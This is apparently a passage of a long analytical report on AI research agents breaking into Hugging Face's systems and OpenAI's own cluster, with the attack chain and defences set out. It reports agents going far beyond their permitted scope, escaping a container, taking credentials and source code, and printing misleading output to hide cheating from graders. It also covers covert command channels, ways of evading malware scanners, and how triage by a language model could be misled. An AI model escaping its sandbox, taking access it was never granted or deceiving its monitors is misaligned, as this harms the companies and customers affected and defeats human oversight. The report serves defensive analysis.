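Once the agents could upload files, they got into Hugging Face's machines through its workers, which opened the files and applied the settings inside them.

### From upload to preview

A user uploads a dataset, often with a configuration file that lists its parts and specifies how to read them. A worker process runs a loader, which reads each new file according to the configuration and converts the beginning into a table. The platform shows those rows on its website and returns them through its API.

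The loader needs some directions from the uploader, such as which files to combine and where the data starts. Many of these directions only describe the data, for example that a column contains dates. Others make the loader open a second file, fetch a web address or calculate a value from a formula. The uploaded data then acts as an instruction, which the worker carries out with its own permissions, and these are much wider than the uploader's. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its access on the outsider's behalf.

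Hugging Face datasets could once include a Python script that ran when somebody loaded them. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, the company first made users opt in to such scripts, then dropped support for them in July 2025 with version 4.0.0 of its datasets library. A year later, the agents got into Hugging Face using files that contained only data and settings.

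Hugging Face's first public account, on 16 July, was slightly misleading on this point. It described two "code-execution paths", one of them a "remote-code dataset loader". The timeline it published eleven days later and OpenAI's report both describe the first flaw as exposing files without running any code.

### The allowlist that held

Before either flaw worked, the agents tried to make the loader fetch data from the cloud metadata service, an internal address where each machine can get information about itself, including temporary credentials. The security company Elastic reports that these attempts failed because the loader accepted only addresses on an allowlist. *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* (Callahan, 2026) states that the list blocked every fetch from outside the platform. The agents had already used the same class of attack, server-side request forgery,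 to get through OpenAI's package store.

But the allowlist was part of the loader and did not cover the worker's other network connections. Once the agents could run their own commands on a worker, they bypassed the loader and obtained temporary credentials from the same metadata service. According to Callahan, Hugging Face has since blocked its pods from reaching that service. Such a block also applies to an intruder's own commands, at least until the intruder controls the underlying machine.

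### A data file that pointed outside itself

The first flaw involved HDF5, a file format that scientists use for large collections of measurements, images and simulation results. An HDF5 file can hold its data directly or, through a feature called external raw storage, name other files that contain the raw data. External raw storage is useful when one laboratory controls all the files.

The agent's 11 July dataset referred to files on the worker's machine. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* explains that the HDF5 library read those files with the worker's permissions, and the worker returned their contents to the agent. One was a system file that listed the worker's startup settings, including its secrets and tokens. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the agent also obtained the worker's source code, which may have helped it search for the second flaw.

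The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, objects to a Black Hat conference speaker's label "HDF5 vulnerability". It points out that the uploaded files were valid and that external storage has been a documented feature since version 1.0.0 in November 1998. Updating the library would not have helped. *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026) adds that Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing its own processing software.

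The HDF Group has an interest in this argument, but its description of the file disclosure matches those of Hugging Face and OpenAI. Leaving the matter to applications means every service that accepts HDF5 files has to discover the feature and block it. The HDF Group accepts some responsibility for this and is working on a profile for untrusted files that would deny outside access by default.

The HDF Group's statement that the incident involved no memory error in HDF5 is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's report. OpenAI says that on the same day an agent used a different HDF5 technique to make a worker read past the end of a block of memory and return part of what was stored there. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the fault was in the HDF5 library or in other software on the worker. The HDF Group may have been discussing only the file disclosure.

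The library has had similar faults. The HDF Group acknowledges in *HDF5 beyond the file*, a summary of an audit of the format and the software around it, that parts of the core library and its tools repeatedly used sizes and positions from a file without checking them. The full audit, *HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026), proposes more than patching individual bugs. The library would first decode a file and check the result, and only then build objects from it. A separate step would decide whether the file may use anything outside itself. These changes were still proposals in September.

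The audit has 14 formal findings. The only one rated critical concerns a service that lets an uploaded file specify external storage while the service's worker can read local files. Hugging Face's service was set up this way, but most scientists who use HDF5 on their own data don't face this risk.

### A setting that ran as code

The second flaw let the agents run commands. Some datasets consist of a description that lists pieces of other files and the position of each piece. To shorten long lists, the description can contain templates, which the loader fills in. The loader used Jinja2, a template language for Python, and did not restrict what a template could do. Jinja2 evaluates any expression in a template, so an uploader could use a template to call general Python functions, including those that start other programs.

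OpenAI reports that an agent first confirmed that a template could run an operating-system command, but did not run one. An agent ran a command this way later that day. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the attack on another worker, so the attack did not require the internal research model once the flaw had been found.

Jinja2 has a restricted mode for untrusted templates, but switching it on might only have delayed the agents. *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026), two entries in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describe ways to escape that mode. Both require control of the template, which anyone uploading a dataset would have had. Updating Jinja2 closes those two routes, but an agent might find another. A loader that only needs to fill in addresses and numbers can instead use plain text substitution, which doesn't evaluate expressions from the uploader.

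### Model files that are programs

People who download models have faced a similar problem for longer. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which import a function by name and call it. If an attacker names a function that runs commands, those commands run when somebody loads the file. Calling functions on load is also a documented feature, since pickle's designers wanted it to save almost any Python object.

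*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reviews earlier searches for malicious models. MalHug found 91 among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face, and ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793.

| Search | Models scanned | Malicious models found | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalHug | About 760,000 | 91 | About 1 in 8,400 |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 | 14 | About 1 in 900 |

The second rate is about nine times the first, probably because the researchers selected and tested models differently. Neither rate includes malicious models that the researchers' detectors missed.

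A single malicious repository can still reach many people. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) links to a case in which the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in one of the platform's top trending repositories, which had more than 200,000 downloads in a day. Automated downloads may account for some of these.

### What scanners miss

According to Pradhan and colleagues, Hugging Face checks uploads with three scanners made for models (JFrog, Guardian and PickleScan) and two general malware services (ClamAV and VirusTotal). Most model scanners are static, meaning they read a pickle file's instructions without running them. They compare the functions the file would import with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. A dynamic scanner loads the file in a controlled environment and records what the file does. This takes more computing power, and a malicious file can behave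 harmlessly during the test.

Lists of forbidden functions are incomplete because a Python installation contains so many functions that nobody has listed every dangerous one. *PickleBall* (2025) describes two test files that exploited this weakness. One used an unlisted function to write to a file, and the other called a forbidden function indirectly. The dynamic scanner recognised the second file, but only after the forbidden call had run. A dynamic scanner therefore needs its own isolated environment.

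Pradhan and colleagues built three new kinds of malicious pickle file and tested them on ten scanners and four model hubs. The most successful kind had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners, up to 50% higher than earlier attacks. It also got past the default restricted loading mode of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. That mode permits only functions on an approved list, so such lists can fail too.

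The researchers designed their test files to evade detection, which many criminals don't bother to do, so the 63% is not the share of malicious uploads that scanners miss. But an agent could also design files this way, changing each one until the scanners accept it. The improvements that Pradhan and colleagues propose would help only somewhat. They raised the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, by 19% for PyTorch's restricted mode and by 5% for a scanner called Fickling.

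Stricter scanning also produces false alarms. If a scanner caught all 91 malicious models in the MalHug search but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 7,600 false alarms. A platform that blocked every flagged model would then block more than 80 harmless models for every malicious one.

Scanning would probably not have stopped the first July upload. The HDF5 file was valid and contained no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect. An HDF5-specific check could have found the reference to an outside file without following it, but someone would first have had to realise that such references were dangerous.

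Scanning can also create copies of stolen data. The agents used public Hugging Face repositories to store tools and data from the intrusion, including live credentials. HiddenLayer reports that Hugging Face sent all files from two of these repositories to VirusTotal for malware checks, and that VirusTotal subscribers can still download them. Deleting the repositories would not remove those copies.

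### Refusing remote code

Some models come with separate Python files that must run before the model works. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that older models used standard parts a configuration file could describe, but a new design may process text or arrange its calculations in a way no existing library supports. Its developers then have to share the code as well as the weights, or every user would have to rewrite it.

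Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user sets an option to trust it. The library then downloads the Python files and runs them with the same privileges as the user's other programs. An attacker could publish an altered copy of a popular model, or take over a respected developer's account and change the original. The exposed write tokens that agents and researchers have found make the second method easier.

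Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories containing custom code across five model hubs. Even if all of them were on Hugging Face, they would make up only about 2% of the 2.1 million models there in January 2026. But they include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, so a company that refuses all remote code may have to do without a model it wants. The researchers also studied more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what the option permits.

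Refusing remote code has also failed for technical reasons. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) describes a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code despite the user's refusal. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) also covered the flaw in June. As with the July template, the attack was in the settings, where few users would look for code.

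In August, a second problem emerged in a Transformers function that saved a model's files to disk before asking the user whether to trust them, and kept them there if the user declined. Kemerer (2026) warned in a notice for the CERT vulnerability database that loading a trusted model later might run those files, and that Hugging Face had not yet provided a fix. The notice advises developers to check for permission before downloading anything.

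A complete ban would also disrupt research, because teams share the code that prepares a dataset along with the data, which lets others repeat an experiment exactly. The trade publication cloudmagazin (2026) argues that banning all such code would slow machine-learning teams "to a crawl". It recommends listing the loaders a team already uses, approving those the team maintains and blocking the rest. It also predicts that if the list blocks normal work, staff will get around it within two weeks. The two-week figure sounds like a guess, but the concern is reasonable, because a rule people routinely bypass provides little protection. An approved list suits a company with a few dozen loaders much better than a public platform that has to open whatever strangers upload.

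### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid pickle's main problem, which is that loading a file can run code. A safetensors file holds a model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged. Unlike pickle, the format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a scanner doesn't have to decide which functions are dangerous.

A report carried by Blizine (2026) calls safetensors the de facto standard on Hugging Face, whereas Pradhan and colleagues call pickle the most popular model format. Both can be true if Pradhan and colleagues include the many older files that people still use.

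Safetensors protects only the file that holds a model's weights, but a model also needs settings and sometimes code. According to Blizine, HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on locally run models that changed a different file, so it worked with safetensors and two other formats. The attack did not affect models that customers used through Hugging Face's own servers. The June flaw in Transformers could also be exploited through a configuration file, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented it.

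Datasets are harder to restrict in this way. Model weights are mostly large tables of numbers, but researchers publish images, sound, text and measurements in formats that older instruments and programs produce. A platform that accepted only one simple format would lose much of this material or have to convert it, and the conversion software would have to open the untrusted files.

### Opening files in isolation

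The defences so far mostly depend on somebody recognising a dangerous feature in advance. On 11 July, the agents found three ways to abuse Hugging Face's workers. OpenAI also reports that the agents tested whether an archive could write files where it shouldn't. A platform that supports many formats should expect to overlook some dangerous features.

Isolated parsing limits what an attacker gains when the loader fails. A small trusted program fetches the uploaded file and places it in a fresh environment without interpreting it. The loader opens the file there, with no access to credentials, a network connection or any other customer's data. A second trusted program collects the rows and checks that they have the expected form and size, and the platform then deletes the environment.

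The table applies this and the narrower defences to the three methods that worked in July.

| Defence | Reference to outside files | Reading beyond a memory block | Template that ran code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing dataset scripts (already done) | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Allowlist in the loader (already in place) | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Refusing references to outside files | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
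| Plain substitution instead of templates | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| No secrets on the worker | Little to expose | Little to expose | Commands run but find little |
| No network access for the worker | No effect | No effect | Commands run but can't reach other systems |

Each narrow fix stops only the flaw it targets. Removing secrets limits the damage from all three flaws, and would do so for undiscovered ones too, because it works regardless of how the attacker took control of the loader.

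The platform also has to cut off the worker's network access. If the worker had held no secrets but kept its connection, the agents could still have requested temporary credentials from the metadata service or attacked internal systems. The block has to cover the platform's own public addresses too, because the agents sent commands to the workers through a dataset on Hugging Face. Cutting off the network alone would not have protected the secrets exposed by the first flaw, because those secrets left the worker as ordinary preview data.

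Callahan concludes from the allowlist's failure that network controls don't help when the flaw is in local processing. This is true of the file disclosure but not of the template attack, because the agents needed the network to control the workers and move beyond them.

Containers can fail to isolate code, as OpenAI's did, so it is safer to open untrusted files in a separate virtual machine. Platforms also need a new environment for each upload, because an attacker who controls a reused one could read the next customer's private dataset or alter its preview.

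### The cost of isolation

Starting a new environment for every file takes time and computing power. A platform can reduce the delay by keeping clean environments ready and by storing each preview, so that only the first visitor has to wait. Very large datasets are harder to handle because a loader may need small pieces from many places in a file, and without a network connection it has to request each one from the trusted program. An attacker may control the loader, so the trusted program should serve only pieces of the uploaded dataset.

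A strict default would also remove some features. A dataset that refers to files elsewhere could lose its preview unless the platform approved each reference. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, The HDF Group asks users which of their workflows need outside storage, linked files or plugins, and which protections would break those workflows. It evidently doesn't know yet how many people the change would affect.

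This loss seems acceptable for a public preview. The dataset's owner can still store the files on the platform, and visitors who trust the files can download and open them locally. A strict default would be a greater loss for scientists who use HDF5 on their own systems, which is a reason to have separate settings for trusted and untrusted files.

A platform that can't isolate every worker immediately can begin by removing credentials from the process that opens uploads and blocking its access to the metadata service. It can then refuse outside references and templates unless a feature needs them. Companies that download models can choose safetensors where it is available, use only versions of custom code that their staff have reviewed, and first load an unfamiliar model on a machine that holds no company credentials.

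## From one compromised worker to the whole cluster

Hugging Face's dataset-preview workers had no need to control other machines, but they could obtain credentials with broader permissions than their own. The agents used these to get further credentials, until they had administrator access to several clusters.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides the escalation into twelve steps and says the agents only read something in ten of them. That count is too high, because it includes uploading the dataset and running code through the template flaw. Delinea also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells software for managing credentials. But trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reaches much the same conclusion. Once the agents could run commands on a worker, they relied almost entirely on credentials the systems accepted and permissions Hugging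 Face had already granted.

### Instructions from a public dataset

Because the agents' base on Modal had no direct network path to the workers, an agent used the template flaw on 11 July to install a small control script on them. According to OpenAI, the script checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset, which served as the agents' command channel. When the script started on a worker, it also uploaded a description of the worker and temporary credentials for the machine hosting the worker.

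Because the workers fetched their own instructions, the agents never had to open a connection into the cluster. Workers normally fetch files from Hugging Face, so these downloads would have been hard to tell from real work. But a worker that prepares previews has little reason to write to a user's repository, so a platform could refuse such writes from its own workers.

That would have closed only one channel. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the main channel was a service that records web requests, which the agents used through more than a hundred single-use addresses. HiddenLayer found four different command-channel programs in the two repositories it studied.

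The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. Many gave them nothing new, because a platform runs many copies of the same program. HiddenLayer describes an agent that attacked six copies of a pod within six minutes and got identical output. Other workers did add something, such as the credentials that agents collected from workers in four cloud regions on 12 July.

The channel also let agents get the results of a break-in they had played no part in. One agent downloaded four result files without contacting a worker, from a public dataset where any visitor could have downloaded them.

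### From the worker to its machine

Each pod in Kubernetes has its own identity and, by default, a token to prove it. The machine that runs the pod has a separate identity with different rights. Hugging Face's workers could request the machine's temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service, and an agent could use them to log in to the cluster as the machine.

An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got this far. At first it could read the details of one machine and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets.

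Agents running on the internal research model got around the limit by requesting tokens for the storage driver, which connects pods to their disks. Kubernetes lets a machine request new tokens for the software it runs, because that software needs them to work. trackr.live reports that the driver's tokens lasted 24 hours and that its role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

Hugging Face also had no rule against privileged pods, which have direct access to the machine they run on. According to noze, an agent created one at 19:53 UTC on 11 July and gained root access to the machine it ran on. The agents then spread to eleven machines, using programs that restarted if removed.

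OpenAI describes a different route to root access from the one in noze's summary. In OpenAI's account, an agent entered a privileged program that was already running. Both accounts are probably right, since HiddenLayer found three routes in the agents' own files. A ban on new privileged pods would have blocked the route in noze's summary but not the one OpenAI describes.

### The cluster's secrets

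Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. Delinea reports that between 20:23 and 21:32 that evening, the agents read the cluster's Secrets, including one that held 136 keys. These included a key to Hugging Face's private network and an administrator credential for its clusters. Hugging Face's engineers traced everything the agents did afterwards to that Secret.

Encrypting the stored Secrets would not have helped. As trackr.live explains, encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, but the cluster decrypts a Secret for any account with permission to read it. Splitting the 136 keys among several Secrets would help only if each program could read just the keys it needs.

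The agents also took a signing key that Hugging Face used to issue identity tokens. A stolen token eventually expires, but somebody with the signing key can keep making new ones, and the service that normally issues tokens has no record of them. A separate signing service can use such a key without releasing it. trackr.live points out that an intruder who controls a program with permission to request signatures can still get false tokens signed. The signing service therefore also has to check who each token is for and how long it lasts.

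The accounts disagree about what the agents did with their forged tokens. Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's July timeline, says investigators saw the tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. But OpenAI reported in August that an agent used a forged token on 12 July to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. OpenAI's version is more likely to be right, since its staff had the agents' transcripts and another month to study them.

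### Other clusters

Hugging Face reached its clusters through an internal connector, a service that gives access to many systems from one place. The company had given the connector a single credential with full administrator rights on all of those clusters. The agents used that credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second, at 22:43 UTC according to noze.

The connector also returned a list of about 54 clusters that the agents could try to enter. OpenAI confirms that the agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, and says they created pods in two connected clusters early on 12 July. Delinea says the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. These accounts may differ because Hugging Face's logs could show every cluster that let the agents in, while OpenAI may have counted only those where a transcript showed what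 an agent did next.

OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours from the first worker to several clusters is also conservative. The first command ran on a worker at 16:07 on 11 July. If noze's time is right, the agents controlled two clusters about six and a half hours later. OpenAI says the agents used the connector at around midnight, which would make it nearly eight hours.

### The private network and the source code

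Hugging Face's staff and build systems reach internal services through a virtual private network (VPN). The stolen network key was meant for automated build jobs, and any device with it could join the VPN. The agents first connected a compromised machine at 21:23 on 11 July, and late the next day they added the Modal customer's machine. Delinea counts 181 enrolments with that key over the campaign.

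The agents reached Hugging Face's source code through the company's network. Access to the repositories required both a valid key and a connection from that network. The keys for the repositories and the network were both in the cluster's Secrets, so reading the Secrets was enough to get past both protections. At 00:50 on 13 July, the agents downloaded four private repositories.

The repository key could also authorise changes. An agent opened a draft change that day, but it was closed without being merged and never reached production. trackr.live credits a policy that controls what the build system may run with stopping malicious edits to build scripts. OpenAI says the draft still triggered the repository's automatic build, which ran a small program that contacted an outside address.

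### What the agents did not reach or change

Hugging Face counted five customer datasets that the agents read. The only other customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server, according to the summary that Schneier quotes. OpenAI describes one agent that downloaded a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and put them in a public dataset. OpenAI also mentions smaller reads, such as ten rows from a protected dataset of model evaluations. Neither company says whether those rows came from any of the five datasets.

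The count of customer content does not include Hugging Face's own information. Besides the source code, the agents took dozens of keys for other companies' services. Swarm traces reports that the agents searched the company's internal Slack for information about their evaluation. HiddenLayer found one file with 55 sets of production settings, which showed how Hugging Face's automation worked and how it created tokens for source code.

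Hugging Face's early finding that its public models, datasets, Spaces and packages were clean still stands. noze adds that the packages and container images match their expected digests, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Altering a package would change its digest, so the match is strong evidence that the software supply chain was not tampered with. This matters because the agents could write to some of the company's source code.

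The agents also failed to reach the platform's main database, although OpenAI says they had obtained production database credentials. The database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses, and two attempts to connect timed out. A smaller database used for dataset previews had no such protection. An agent logged in to it with a permanent password from a worker's settings, but Hugging Face found no changes or bulk copying.

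In the company's cloud account, the machine's limited role blocked every change the agents tried to make. The agents had marked the destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether an account has permission without carrying out the action, so the refusals prevented no immediate damage. They do show that the agents could not have carried out those actions with those credentials. Delinea also counts 84 refused operations on the company's credential store and cluster keys. All of these controls worked without anyone having to notice the attack in time.

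### OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July

Six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, agents moved through OpenAI's research systems in a similar way. According to OpenAI, they escaped from the Artifactory container at 15:59 UTC by exploiting the known Linux kernel flaw. At 16:35, they used tokens belonging to one of the cluster's management programs to create a privileged pod. That pod failed to attach a copy of a machine's disk, but a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards. The agents also became administrators of the cluster.

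Earlier, at 14:43, the agents took tokens for OpenAI's automated build platform from a compromised worker and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from a central service. The secrets included keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the sensors, but an intruder with those credentials might have been able to.

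The kernel flaw gave the agents a route they hadn't needed at Hugging Face. The other weaknesses were similar to those at Hugging Face: broad tokens on a compromised machine, a privileged pod, and many secrets that one identity could read. Two cases don't show how common these weaknesses are, but Hugging Face's mistakes were probably not unusual, since OpenAI made similar ones despite being a much larger company with its own security staff.

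### Counting what a worker can reach

A defender can draw a system like this as a map with five assets as points: a worker, its machine, the cluster's secrets, the other clusters and the source code. An arrow from one asset to another means that anyone who controls the first can get a credential that gives access to the second.

| Arrow | Credential | Control that removes the arrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
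| Worker → machine | Temporary credentials from the metadata service | Block workers from that service |
| Machine → secrets | Tokens for the storage driver | Limit the driver to the rights it needs |
| Secrets → other clusters | Shared administrator credential | Give each cluster its own limited credential |
| Secrets → source code | Stored keys for the network and repositories | Issue short-lived identities to individual build jobs |

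An intruder on the worker can reach all four other assets. If the defender removes the first arrow, the intruder can reach none of them. Removing the second leaves only the machine within reach, and removing either of the last two leaves three within reach.

On this map, blocking the metadata service is clearly the best choice, and Delinea calls it the most valuable single cut in the real chain. But OpenAI's report says an agent read the connector's credential using a worker's own Kubernetes token. This suggests a fifth arrow, directly from the worker to the secrets, which changes the result.

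| Arrow removed | Assets within reach on the first map | Assets within reach with the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Worker → machine | 0 | 3 |
| Machine → secrets | 1 | 4 |
| Secrets → other clusters | 3 | 3 |
| Secrets → source code | 3 | 3 |

When the map includes the shortcut, blocking the metadata service protects only the machine, and limiting the storage driver protects nothing. The defender has to remove both arrows into the secrets to get the number down to one. Removing the shared administrator credential protects the other clusters on either map, because it works however the intruder reached the secrets.

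A map of the real system would have had many more than five arrows, and some would have needed two credentials at once, as reaching the source code did. Software can do the counting, but only for arrows somebody has recorded. The agents found theirs by trying thousands of actions, so a platform also needs to test its map by attacking its own systems.

### Making the cuts

Blocking the metadata service is mostly a change of settings, but some programs use the machine's credentials to reach cloud storage or other services, and they stop working if an administrator turns access off. Each of those programs first needs its own identity with its own permissions. Hugging Face set this up after the intrusion for programs that didn't yet have their own identity.

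Short-lived credentials help only if they expire well before an attack can finish. The storage driver's tokens lasted 24 hours, far longer than the agents needed to take over two clusters. A cloud credential that HiddenLayer found in the agents' public repositories was valid for about six hours. Even much shorter lifetimes would not stop an intruder who still controlled the worker and could keep requesting new credentials, so the worker's identity also needs narrow permissions.

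Delinea notes that the agents used the machine's credentials from addresses at two outside hosting companies, and that restricting the credentials by address would have blocked this. The restriction would need to allow only the individual machine, not the whole private network, because the agents had joined that network.

Admission rules check each new pod before it starts and can refuse privileged pods. Hugging Face says it has deployed stricter admission rules. A platform can't ban privileged pods completely, because some storage and networking software needs privileged access. An intruder who gets into one of these exempt programs gets its access to the machine. Exempt programs are easier to protect if they never share a machine with workers that open strangers' files.

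Separate clusters limit an intruder only if their credentials are separate too. Hugging Face ran many clusters, but anyone who held the connector's credential could access all of them. Using one credential saves staff from maintaining dozens. A company that wants to keep a single connector could have it request a temporary credential for one cluster at a time, with only the rights the task needs.

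SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the same measures that were recommended before AI agents: least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the identities that programs use. This advice is sound, but security teams usually judge weaknesses one at a time, and several of those at Hugging Face might have looked tolerable on their own. For example, a storage driver that can create pods is a modest risk until a worker can obtain its token. Platforms can start by tracing every credential that the workers that open uploads can obtain, and first remove any that lead to another cluster or to source code.

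## Detecting agent activity

Narrow credentials limit how far an intruder can go, but somebody still has to notice the intrusion and act. Security software at Hugging Face linked the signs of the July attack, but the alert did not wake anyone in time. Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff looked into agents' misbehaviour and let the tests continue.

### What a platform can observe

Defenders use telemetry, the logs and sensor data that show what is happening on their systems. Four kinds of log cover most of what the agents did at Hugging Face.

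| Log | What it records | What the July agents did that it could show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Programs that start on a machine, and what started them | A dataset worker running a system command | Code that runs inside the worker without starting a new program |
| Network | Addresses a machine contacts, and how often | A worker fetching instructions every five seconds | The contents of encrypted traffic |
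| Cluster | Requests to Kubernetes | A new privileged pod, and the reading of many Secrets | Anything that doesn't go through Kubernetes |
| Cloud identity | Which credential made a request, and from where | A worker machine's credentials in use at an outside company | Credentials that other companies issued |

The agents' first success, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, would have left little trace in these logs. The worker opened a file, which it does routinely, and returned the contents as preview rows. There was no unusual command for the process log to record until 16:07, eleven and a half hours later.

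The stolen credentials might have revealed the attack sooner. OpenAI reports that they were on the agents' message board by 05:04, and that another agent later used one through the browser of an outside screenshot service. A platform that tracks where each credential is normally used could have detected that request.

Network logs are of limited use because the agents sent instructions and results through request-capture sites, paste sites and Hugging Face's own datasets. noze points out that these domains have excellent reputations, so a filter for known malicious addresses lets the traffic through. Elastic recommends looking for destinations that a worker has not contacted before. That would catch a request-capture site, but not traffic to Hugging Face itself.

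An intruder with root access can also switch off a machine's sensors or falsify their data. Kubernetes and the cloud provider keep their logs outside that machine, so those logs stay reliable for longer.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Security tools at large organisations produce more alerts than staff can investigate. Hugging Face therefore uses language models to triage alerts, or sort them by importance. The company says that correlating several signals exposed the compromise. A refused request, an unfamiliar connection and a new pod may each have an innocent explanation, but innocent explanations are less likely if all three involve the same worker within an hour.

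Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July presents this as a success. Its later timeline seems to have been more critical, judging by the conclusions other companies drew from it. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* reports that the AI security tools combined the events into a coherent signal, but the alert's priority was too low to wake the response team in time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* agrees that the correlation worked but the alert failed to get people's attention.

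noze gives a different explanation, that correlation was what was missing. But it also says that nothing raised the alerts' priority as it should have, which is close to the other two accounts. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports the view that the software made the connection.

Kaspersky reports that Hugging Face's defences had earlier blocked many server-side request forgery attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Security software often logs a blocked attack as routine because the defence worked. But a dataset has no good reason to point the loader at the cloud metadata service, so even one blocked request of this kind was worth investigating. The agents made these attempts before they had successfully exploited either flaw, when a person could still have prevented the break-in.

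The time of the first alert is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. But that Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday.

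In the Journal passage that OODA Loop reproduces, "two days later" is ambiguous. It could mean two days after the break-in, or two days after Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief science officer, first looked at the logs of what the Journal calls the weekend attack.

The dates would be consistent if the software produced its signal on the Saturday and people took it up on the Monday, but this is an inference and doesn't establish the exact hours. The security team had responded by the time of the agents' last action, since noze says that action came after the team had cut network access. The last action came more than 57 hours after the first worker returned its secrets.

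A weekend gap would also explain one of the improvements Hugging Face announced, that a serious alert now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". If a responder had isolated the workers within an hour of the first command at 16:07, the agents would not yet have created their privileged pod or read the cluster's Secrets. Kaspersky advises companies to run drills that time how quickly key staff respond at night and on weekends.

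An intruder could mislead a language model that triages alerts, because the model reads text that the intruder may have written. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes printed misleading output to hide their cheating from an automated grader, but found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. An agent that suspected a model was reading a platform's logs could try to mislead it in the same way. Letting a triage model raise an alert's priority is safer than letting it dismiss alerts based on text from an untrusted source.

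### Why most alerts are false

The low priority of the July alert looks like carelessness, but a platform that woke somebody for every suspicious event would wake them constantly.

Suppose a platform records 10 million events a day, of which 4,000 are hostile. (The July agents averaged about 3,900 actions a day, though not all on Hugging Face's machines.) A detection rule catches 90% of the hostile events and misfires on 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 3,600 genuine alerts and 99,960 false ones, so the genuine share is

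3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 99,960) ≈ 3.5%.

The rule is quite accurate, but it is subject to the base-rate problem. Harmless events outnumber hostile ones by about 2,500 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

The platform could instead raise an alert only when a second rule, equally accurate and independent of the first, also fires. Together, the two rules would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of hostile events and misfire on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless ones. That would leave 3,240 genuine alerts and about 1,000 false ones, raising the genuine share to about 76%.

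Real signals are rarely independent, because one harmless change can set off several rules. When engineers release a new version of a worker, it may start unfamiliar programs, contact new addresses and hit permission errors, all within minutes. If the second rule misfires 20% of the time when the first does, instead of 1%, false alerts rise to about 20,000 and the share of alerts that are genuine falls to 14%.

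| Rule | Genuine alerts a day | False alerts a day | Genuine share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | 3,600 | 99,960 | 3.5% |
| Two independent signals | 3,240 | About 1,000 | 76% |
| Two signals that often misfire together | 3,240 | About 20,000 | 14% |
| One strict signal | 400 | About 100 | 80% |

The strict signal in the last row catches only 10% of hostile events, but it flags just one harmless event in 100,000. It would be useless against a patient human intruder who makes 20 moves a day, because about two genuine alerts would be mixed in with 100 false ones. If an agent makes thousands of attempts, a platform can miss most of them and still detect the agent, as long as someone believes one of the alerts.

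Even with the two independent signals, about 4,240 alerts a day would remain. At five minutes each, checking them would take 44 people a full eight-hour shift. That workload is a practical reason to automate triage, and to group alerts by worker or account so that staff judge a few dozen cases instead.

Grouping events by worker also makes jumps in volume much easier to see. noze's daily count fell to 1,135 actions on 10 July, then rose nearly sevenfold to 7,677 on 11 July. But 7,677 events are less than 0.1% of 10 million, so the platform's total traffic would barely have changed.

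The lull could also mislead a defender who had seen the earlier probing into thinking the intruder had given up. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a post-mortem by security executives describes a slightly different pattern, starting with two days of reconnaissance, but it also places the most intense day after a quiet day.

### Rules about what an intruder achieves

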